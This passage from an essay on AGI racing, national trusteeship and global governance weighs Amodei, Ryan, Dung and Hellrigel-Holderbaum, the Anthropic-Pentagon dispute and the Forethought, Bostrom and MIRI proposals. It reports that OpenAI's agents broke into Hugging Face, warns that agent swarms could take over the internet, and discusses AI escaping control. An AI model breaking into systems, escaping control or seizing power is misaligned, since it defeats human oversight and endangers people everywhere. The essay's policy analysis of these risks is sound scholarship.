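Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, accepts Amodei's account of the danger but objects to the coalition he proposes in response. A biological weapon designed with AI would kill people whether or not their governments were members. Any system for managing such risks has to give inspectors access to the places where the danger is, and the countries it governs have to accept its rules. Ryan thinks a closed group would struggle with both. It could inspect its members, which it already trusts, but the laboratories it worries about would be outside. The countries outside would also have had no part in writing the rules.

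Ryan also notes that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits. Yet many have weak hospitals and poorly defended power grids, so they could suffer most from an engineered virus or a cyberattack. Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting safety standards, and a United Nations process on how to verify them. He also wants a body broader than any coalition to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

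Amodei's defenders have two fair replies. First, any country that meets the club's standards could join, and ideally the whole world would. One standard is that members must not use AI to tyrannize their people, and excluding countries that do is no more unfair than excluding torturers from a treaty against torture. Second, Ryan's nuclear precedents are less inclusive than he suggests, because the non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their bombs while its other members promised not to build any.

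The reply about torture works for rules on repression, which democracies can adopt without anyone's permission, but not for rules on dangerous models, which are only useful if rivals follow them too. Amodei's own analogy supports this, since Atoms for Peace led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the Soviet Union as a founding member in 1957.

Anthropic argues that talks with China on safety will go best when America has a large lead. Bohr expected an offer made from such a lead to look like coercion, and Molotov's reaction to the Baruch plan bore him out. A weaker China might have more reason to accept, as Anthropic could reply, but a government can sign an agreement under pressure and keep working in secret. Ryan himself raises a case that is awkward for a country offering itself as trustee. In 2001 negotiators gave up on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological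 weapons, after a decade of work, because the United States rejected the draft.

### When the trustee changes

The colleague also assumed in the speech that a democracy would remain one after building AGI. Amodei doesn't take this for granted. Among holders of AI, democracies worry him most after the Chinese Communist Party, and he compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it.

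His reason is also what makes autocracies with AI so frightening. A president who orders the army to arrest the opposition needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some would refuse. If a handful of people can run a drone army, only they need to obey. The law may not change in time either. Amodei thinks an American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. Until recently this would have been pointless, because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. In June he added that officials can already buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

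For foreigners, the whole reason to prefer a democracy as trustee of AGI is that elections, courts and a free press constrain its government. If AGI lets whoever holds office evade these checks, winning the race could remove that reason. A former democracy with a decisive advantage would be at least as dangerous to Malawi as China would be with the same advantage.

Amodei warns of one country's armed forces owning a country of geniuses while nobody else has anything similar, and then recommends that a coalition of democracies gain predominance. He would presumably say that the members could restrain one another. But in Anthropic's better future, every frontier laboratory is in the United States, so the other members would have no comparable AI of their own. They have some leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply machines, chips and memory that American companies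 need. But under the June terms, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, which would give away much of that leverage.

A defender can reply that a democracy is able to pass laws against all this, while China's citizens can only hope that their rulers show restraint. Amodei has proposed several such laws. He wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and he wants anyone facing government action to have AI as good as the government's. These proposals are sensible, and being able to adopt them is an advantage. But he also complains that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI could go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. A democracy that limits itself before building AGI is therefore a much better trustee than one that promises to add the limits once it has won.

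### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic has already tried to set limits of this kind. The Defense Department wanted to use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The following month the department formally labeled it a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that label (Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) gives the dates). Anthropic's lawyer later told a court that the government normally reserves the label for firms from countries it considers adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic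 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Weeks before the dispute, Amodei had written that democracies needed his company's AI to defend themselves.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company". This is the service argument's premise about authority, and Amodei partly agrees with it, since he lists AI companies among the possible threats to democracy. An army also has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse to work during a battle. But the department went beyond buying its AI elsewhere and barred the use of Anthropic's products in work for the department.

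Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 28 August, a judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

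Someone who believes that democracies make good trustees can find support in this dispute, which is hard to imagine happening in China. A company defied the government, criticised it in public, took it to court and won one of its two cases. Employees in the AI field were among those who filed briefs in California, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

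The dispute also shows how fragile the limits are. If the courts let the government treat a limit inside a model as a security risk, companies will hesitate to build one, and the only dependable limits will be legal ones. The phrase "all lawful purposes" would then allow whatever the law has not yet forbidden, which Amodei says could include recording every conversation on the street. In June, with both cases still undecided, he asked Congress to ban autonomous weapons domestically and restrict the bulk purchase of data. Anthropic's May paper on staying ahead of China, published while the company was suing the Pentagon, covers neither subject.

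Foreigners hardly figured in the case. Only the exception for autonomous weapons would have protected people abroad, who are the most likely targets of such weapons. But Anthropic wanted that exception for its own reasons and could have dropped it in a settlement. In June, the government that was fighting the company over these limits also ordered it to deny all foreigners access to its best models.

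### What a trustee would have to accept

A defender may object that no state has ever been anybody's ideal trustee, and that democracies only have to do better than the alternative. If the choice really is between Washington and Beijing, that is a strong reply, and a person can reasonably help the less bad side. But it depends on Altman's claim that there is no third option, and an agreement between the leading powers would be one. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026. Being the less bad side also doesn't entitle a state to the trust that the colleague is asking for. To deserve that, it would have to accept conditions such as these:

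1. It protects foreigners from its own AI by law. A ban on mass surveillance would cover Nairobi as well as Ohio, and a Kenyan could go to an American court to enforce it.
2. It lets outsiders check its AGI project, including inspectors from rival countries, and does so while the race is still close.
3. It gives the people it endangers a say before it takes the risk. They need not vote in its elections, but their governments should help to decide how much danger is acceptable and which tests a system must pass.
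4. It shares the benefits without asking for loyalty in return. Medicines would reach people in Chengdu on the same terms as people in Warsaw, even if the chips did not.
5. It divides control at home, so that no president, general or chief executive can direct AGI alone, and it does this before the system exists.
6. It names in advance the circumstances in which it would give up its lead or share control. The League's mandates were at least supposed to end, and Britain's over Iraq did, in 1932.

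## Whether racing a rival protects anyone

A country that met all those conditions would still have to build AGI first. The colleague's speech to the Chinese researcher depends on the beliefs that somebody will race whatever she does, that the democracies can win, and that people will be safer if they do. The service argument depends on the same beliefs, because a project that leaves Americans in more danger does not defend them. Cosmopolitans need an opinion on these beliefs too, because if racing is the safest course for everyone, they are wrong to say that a national AGI project endangers foreigners without justification.

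### What has to be true for racing to make sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is bad even for the nation that would probably win. By their definition, a nation races when most of what it does about advanced AI is meant to get it to AGI first. It avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its competitors'. A nation that spends heavily on AI for its hospitals and tests every model thoroughly isn't racing in this sense.

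Racing is in a nation's interest, on the usual argument, if four things are true:

1. Somebody could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not has a decisive advantage.
3. The nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept all four and ask what the race itself would do. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A system could pursue goals of its own and take control. Its owners could use an obedient system to seize power. A frightened rival could start a war to prevent that. Disruptions could come too quickly for societies to recover. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer governed anything. Research on making AI do what its makers intend would help with the first. The others need laws, treaties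 and time, and faster AI research doesn't speed up legislation.

A race also leaves less time for the technical research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Defenders of speed answer that researchers need powerful models to study. That was a good answer in 2023, when, as Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), looking for these dangers in the models of the day was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, so the argument for hurrying towards better ones is now weaker.

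Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign numbers to the outcomes of a nation's choice, intending only to rank them, and revise the numbers as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
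| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a nation does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is the trap Parfit described. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing is no longer the dominant strategy (the best one whatever the other side does) by the third row. This is barely true, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious leader would still race.

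Their case therefore depends on the last row, where it depends on trusting the rival to hold back. If *p* is the chance that the rival does so, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one third.

The weakest step is raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper justifies this by saying that cooperation would reduce the risks and make war less likely, but a defender of racing will say that promises from Beijing are worth very little. A stronger argument for a similar result is that a system built in a hurry can escape whether or not a rival exists, so racing alone should lose some of its value too. If that value falls from 3 to 2 and the rest of the third row stays the same, holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. A nation with no rival close behind could be careful, but by the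 paper's definition it would then have stopped racing.

### How decisive a lead would be

Defenders of racing tend to picture a level of ability at which AI defeats everything weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead over a rival may matter more. For example, a nation with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

Several things could keep the gap small. Spies can steal a model's weights, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies will soon be able to stop a determined state. Catching up is also easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that armies also need factories. Drones require minerals, components, energy and trained units, and one country could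 have the best model for mathematics while its rival had AI in more of its factories and vehicles.

The evidence has since moved against the sceptics in one respect. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, a lead could grow by itself, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had been driving much faster progress since about the summer. A lead of a few months might soon matter as much as a lead of years once did. But faster progress also makes it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, in which case no country would hold a decisive advantage. Bauschard complains that Amodei describes AI as liable to escape human control when he writes about safety, but as obedient to its government when he writes about China. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same risks and would be dangerous even if they avoided them.

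### The security dilemma

When one country arms out of fear, its neighbour sees only the weapons and arms in turn, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike and attackers have the advantage. A fortress is plainly for defence, but a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own power grid or shut down another's, and nobody outside the laboratory can tell which its owner intends.

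Chip controls also look different to each side. An American official who fears Chinese drones sees the controls as a precaution, while a Chinese official sees them as a rival's attempt to secure a lasting lead by removing his country's means of catching up.

Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were nearing AGI. Anyone who finds this paranoid could consider the reverse. If American spies learned that a laboratory in Hangzhou was a month from AGI, the colleague, who believes that the first owner of AGI will dominate everyone else, would want it stopped, by sabotage if necessary. His belief gives officials in Beijing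 the same reason to stop the laboratory where he works.

If a lead in AGI is not decisive, a country can recover from coming second, so avoiding that isn't worth great risks. If a lead is decisive, the losing side has a strong reason to strike before the winner finishes. Racing makes most sense between these cases, where the advantage is large enough to matter and the rival either doesn't foresee it or can't stop it. Nuclear weapons might deter a desperate attack, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could weaken that deterrent by helping to find submarines and leaving commanders less time to decide.

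In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy based on this fear. They argued that the great powers should be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, using missiles only as a last resort, to deter anyone from building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt it would last. As algorithms improve, a project needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide, and if its defenders learn to stop cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left to use against it.

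### The best case for carrying on

In every row of the table, a nation that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a nation should do if it were certain its rival would race no matter what. They reply that nobody can be certain of this, because a nation that races makes its rival more likely to race.

In July 2025 they could also argue that no real race was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. That claim has since become much harder to defend. By June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

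Verification is the hardest problem for an agreement. Analysts at Chatham House, a British research institute, argue that enforceable limits are politically infeasible for both countries at present. They say China cannot give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to let a treaty bind an industry it prefers to leave alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that inspections can leak secrets and that enforcement would have to be very strong, since even a small breach might matter if AGI gave a decisive advantage.

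If inspectors caught a cheating rival early enough for the other nation to resume its own work and end up no worse off than in an ordinary race, the 0 in the last column of the table would become a 1. In the bottom row, holding back would then be the better choice even for a nation that thought its rival would probably cheat.

A lead can also leave room for caution. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. In the better of the two futures Anthropic described in May, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is almost exactly the delay he wants. On this view, chip controls provide time for safety work, and a government that could carry on alone has something to give up when it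 proposes that both sides slow down.

This argument for being ahead is better than any of the arguments for racing. But it works only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety, and a company that has just pulled ahead has customers and shareholders who would rather it didn't. Officials in Beijing also can't easily tell whether Americans intend to use their lead for safety or to press their advantage.

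### Amodei changes his mind

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies did. On 12 September he called for a slowdown because AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

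His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', as some banks do with regulators, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

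Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. But Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see this as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Both were also preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Outside evaluators would help by letting each company check whether the other was keeping its word. Congress could also settle the matter for all the companies with a law, but no legislature can do that for America and China.

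Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model on which everyone else builds, and that the plan threatens both. Open models could not meet the plan's conditions, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. China is ahead in open models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Leavy is right that this gives China influence, especially in poorer countries. But the reason for fearing a Chinese lead was that it could give China the power to dominate the world, and a popular free model gives its maker nothing like that power.

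Other critics worried about what the plan would do to relations with China. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged readers to take the warning seriously without using it as cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Amodei makes that difficult by saying, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run the risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", although the break-in that had alarmed him was carried out by an American company's agents. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, a July commentary by 钟言 (2026) on the website of the party's theory journal, had used the same break-in to argue that America's market-led approach could send AI out of control.

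In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official reading this would learn that the Americans wanted his government's help and still meant to keep its companies behind.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump initially rejected the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for days earlier, telling reporters at his Doonbeg resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then spent a day repeatedly calling AI risk a hoax on social media, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He said the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the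 Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

By the end of September, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little more detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

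Chinese officials also take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The government's latest safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The strongest statement came on 16 November in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no single country can manage such risks alone.

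Outsiders disagree about how significant this is. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

青原 does not ask anyone to slow down, and presents the security dilemma as seen from Beijing, blaming export controls and exclusive clubs for destroying trust between the great powers. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This makes sense if the main problem is a lack of trust, but it postpones dealing with the threat to human survival, and 青原 also complains that rules arrive long after the technology has changed. Meanwhile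 Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing scientists' call to ban AI that improves itself without human approval, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Neither government has agreed to slow down, but a president who had called the danger a hoax was discussing guardrails with his main rival about two months later. In September, Amodei called for the slowdown he had thought impossible in January. People who say the race is unavoidable are predicting what a few dozen powerful people will decide, and some of those people have been changing their minds.

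### Questions of fact and questions of value

Most of this dispute is about facts, such as how long a lead would last, whether China would keep an agreement, whether inspectors could tell if it didn't, and how much haste raises the risk of catastrophe. A cosmopolitan has to answer these questions just as a nationalist does, and caring equally about everyone gives her no special insight into them. Some of the answers may come too late to be useful, because nobody can be certain whether AGI gives a decisive advantage until someone builds it.

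The moral questions are how bad foreign domination would be compared with extinction, how much more a compatriot counts than a foreigner, and how much danger a nation may impose on people who never agreed to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the first question, but they note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, racing is even worse than their numbers imply.

The facts can make some of the moral questions irrelevant. In the earlier example of a nation of 340 million, racing cut the risk of foreign domination by 10 percentage points, and the nation, counting only its own people, gained 17 million lives and lost 3.4 million. Suppose the 10-point estimate holds only if AGI gives a decisive advantage, and the chance of that is one in five. The reduction in risk then shrinks to 2 points and the gain to 3.4 million lives. That only equals the loss, so racing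 gives the nation's own people no net benefit, and it harms them if it also makes the rival hurry.

Once racing leaves Americans worse off, no amount of extra weight for compatriots can justify it. Counting each American as six foreigners, or as six hundred, only makes the loss to Americans count for more.

### What a patriot would owe

If racing harms everyone, the researcher can refuse her colleague on national grounds, without appealing to the interests of Kenyans. She may owe her country a debt, and its adversaries may be dangerous, but neither gives her a duty to make her fellow citizens less safe. Similarly, a pharmacist who owes a friend a favour doesn't have to supply a drug he asks for if it would poison him.

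She can still have other duties to her country, such as protecting model weights from theft. That is useful whether or not the country races, because it can't use its lead to spend more time on safety if spies can steal that lead overnight. It is less clear that she has a duty to help keep chips from China. Slowing competitors is half of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean by racing, and chip controls add to the fears that make an agreement harder. But they also preserve the lead that would allow a slowdown, so a patriot who favours restraint could reasonably support or oppose them.

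She also chooses only for herself, while the table describes two governments. If both are already racing, her resignation will not move the United States to a different column, and what she owes depends on whether her own work makes the race more or less dangerous.

Elected officials have secret intelligence about Chinese projects, so her colleague may say that she should leave all this to them. That intelligence is a good reason to trust them on how close China is, but a poorer reason to trust them on whether anyone can control the system she is training, which she probably knows more about than they do. If she had deferred to the President on that question, she would have believed in September that the danger was a hoax and in November that it called for joint guardrails with China.

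## What serving humanity would mean in practice

If the researcher in California decides to judge the danger for herself and use her skills to serve everyone, nobody can accept her service on humanity's behalf, tell her what humanity needs, or dismiss her for doing the job badly. The United States, by contrast, can give her a job, a manager and a list of tasks. If the work goes wrong, Congress can hold hearings and voters can remove the people who ordered it.

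### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) gives the best-known version of this difficulty. Like Hobbes, he thinks justice needs a sovereign. A just society depends on huge numbers of people following the same rules for years, and each of them needs to know that the others will. Even if nearly everyone wants to be fair, they need an authority to settle the rules and stop a few rebels from undermining them. No authority does this for the whole world, so a person who wants to live on just terms with everyone can do little more than be ready to support the right institutions if they ever become possible.

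Nagel also explains why fellow citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners. A state makes its laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey, so they can ask it to justify the inequalities those laws produce. An American border guard keeps a Kenyan out by force, but doesn't ask him to accept American immigration law as his own.

All this concerns how to share wealth and opportunity, so it would weaken a Kenyan's claim to an equal share of the profits from AGI but would barely affect the duty not to endanger him. Nagel says that states may expect others to leave them alone only if they don't harm outsiders, that everyone owes the most basic duties to everyone else, and that people can avoid violating rights without institutions. He thinks people need institutions mainly for rescue, which no one can organise alone on a world scale.

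Suppose the villages along a river have no flood authority. A farmer there needs no official to know that she shouldn't cut through the bank to water her own fields. She can't build a dyke alone, because a dyke with gaps protects nobody. But that doesn't free her of every duty about the dyke, since she can at least call a meeting.

Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, uses this kind of argument against Nagel. Nagel agrees with Hobbes and Kant that people without a state must create one, because they can't secure their rights otherwise. He therefore accepts that people can have a duty to build an institution that doesn't exist yet, so its absence can't prove that they owe each other nothing. Attila Mraz argues that Nagel's reasons for leaving the state of nature are also reasons for a global authority.

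Nagel would answer that we only have a duty to set up peace and law with whichever community is at hand, because a state can protect basic rights more or less locally. Kenya can punish murder without help from Brazil, but it can't protect its people by itself from an AI system that escapes control abroad. When a state can't protect its people alone, Nagel's reason for having states is also a reason for an institution larger than the state, at least to deal with that danger.

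Miklosi also doubts that governments merely use force against foreigners at the border. Governments claim a right to control the border and expect foreigners to respect that right, so by Nagel's own test they owe foreigners a justification. A coalition that told every country to stop training advanced AI would likewise be asking Kenyans to uphold its rules, so it would owe them a justification, not just charity.

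Nagel ends his essay by speculating that power usually comes first and legitimacy follows, as people press the powerful to rule more fairly. The thirteen former American colonies could agree to unite only by protecting slavery, but later generations fought to reform the union they made. Accepting an unfair AGI institution now and improving it afterwards might not work, because rulers gave way in the past partly when they needed people's taxes and soldiers or feared a revolution. A project with a decisive advantage might not need or fear anyone, so its members, like a trustee state, would have to accept fair terms before it gained that advantage.

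Lack of accountability is still a problem, because until there is an institution to answer to, a researcher who says she serves humanity is deciding for herself what humanity wants, much as AI executives do. This is a good reason to prefer kinds of service that need no mandate, such as not endangering people and helping to build an institution that could tell her what they want.

### Three proposed institutions

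Several people have proposed such bodies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies and let the whole world buy shares. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, an institute that campaigns for an international halt, argue that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

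| Proposal | Members | Control | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | Nine founding countries: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join. | The US has 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. | A tenth of the equity and cheap, restricted access to models, for countries that stop training the most advanced AI |
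| Bostrom's open investment | Anyone who can buy shares, including foreign governments | Shareholders and directors, under the host country's laws | Dividends, tax revenue, and whatever charitable shareholders give away |
| The MIRI agreement | The US and China first, then as many countries as possible | An Executive Council that starts with the US and China | Continued use of existing AI, and protection from the danger |

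Forethought admits that its list of founders is "unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States. The checks are substantial. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. A two-thirds vote would also decide what goals the AI may have and when to release it.

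The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they could decide even the largest questions without outside votes. Half of the tenth set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half by population. If about 190 countries shared it, India would get roughly 0.9 per cent and Malawi 0.04 per cent. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India, with over a sixth of the world's people, would have to buy a larger stake to get one.

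Bostrom points out that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity from ownership. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, he calculates that the global Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The figure for global share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so his own model would be a little less unequal.

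But the farmer in Malawi owns nothing in either case. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and hopes that governments, churches and charities might buy shares on their behalf. The comparison also measures ownership rather than control. Bostrom's example includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which would go to founders. If one share in a hundred were of that class and the rest had one vote each, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have 91 per cent of the votes.

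The host government would also keep its power to restrict sales abroad. After the order of June 2026, it is easy to imagine a Kenyan pension fund owning part of a model that no Kenyan was allowed to use. Bostrom's best argument is that ownership changes people's motives. A Chinese official with savings in an American AI company has less reason to sabotage it, and an American senator with shares has less reason to seize it.

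Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top chips (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. The proposal would also ban some research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year.

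The proposal openly "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and its drafters say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They also thought governments could police the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to break it. But AI now does much of the work of building AI, so inspectors would have to watch the models as well as the people.

For a cosmopolitan, the MIRI agreement does the most to reduce the danger, because it removes the risk to Kenyans instead of paying them a dividend to bear it. Giving up the American lead counts against the agreement only if that lead was protecting everyone. The agreement's weakness is that two governments would decide for the whole world when to lift the ban. A cosmopolitan would want the most exposed countries to have seats on the council before then.

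The other two proposals mostly include more people in the project. Forethought's expands it from one country to nine and gives the eight newcomers real power to restrain it, while Bostrom's opens it to people with savings. Either could be better for foreigners than a purely American project, and someone who thinks a halt is impossible could reasonably support Forethought's as the next best option. But both would still build superintelligence without asking most of the people it endangered. Judged by the conditions for a trustee state, Forethought's proposal does fairly well on dividing control and much worse on giving those people a say.

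### What one researcher can do

None of these institutions exists, so a researcher has to choose among smaller options. She could join a national project and press for limits from within, as Bohr did. She would learn of dangers that outsiders hear about too late, and she could object to a training run before it started. But she would have to accept secrecy and would probably lose some of her freedom to quit.

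She might also find that the people she needs to persuade know less than she does. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. So a secret programme can have very little of the accountability that seemed to set the state apart from humanity.

A job like this can also change the person who takes it. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel describes how official roles, even an infantryman's, can give people "a feeling of moral insulation". They have special duties, they are free of some ordinary restraints, and they can say they are only doing their job. Nagel accepts that a role can change what a person ought to do. But anyone who joins an AGI project in order to restrain it should keep a list of what has changed because she was there, and if the list is empty after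 a year, she is helping to build AGI without restraining it.

She could also take part on stated terms. She might agree to test models and protect their weights but not to make the models more capable, or to stay only while an outside team has the power to halt training. Her manager then has something definite to accept or refuse. She may lose the offer, and if the work is secret, she may never find out whether the project is keeping to her terms.

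Terms set by many researchers are harder to ignore than terms set by one. Two of the reasons Forethought gives for why the United States might accept an international project are that foreign researchers may grow nervous about helping one country dominate everyone else, and that the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project at all. This reluctance already gives researchers bargaining power as a group, even if each of them feels powerless.

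Refusing to work on AGI is the simpler choice for a researcher. She stops adding to the danger, and if she can explain why, she may lead others to think again. Joseph Rotblat could not explain why he left the Manhattan Project, so his colleagues learned nothing from his leaving. A researcher who refuses also gives up her salary and whatever she would have found out on the inside, and she may lose her visa.

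She could also work with scientists in other countries, including rival ones. They could issue joint statements, but technical work on verification may be more useful, because any agreement to slow down needs a way to check what data centres are doing. Scher and colleagues say that methods of checking this remotely are at an early stage and that, for now, inspectors would need physical access to the chips. They also expect inspectors to interview researchers, so verification would depend partly on people who are willing to answer a foreign inspector's questions honestly.

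This work is slow and may lead nowhere. It can also attract suspicion, and export rules limit what she may share. But of her choices, it answers Nagel most directly, because it helps build what he says is missing.

### Whether someone else would take the job

Her colleague objects to every option except joining. The colleague argues that if she turns the job down, the project will hire somebody else by the end of the month and AGI will arrive on the same day. She will have lost her influence, and refusing will only have eased her conscience. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, which he thought would go on without him.

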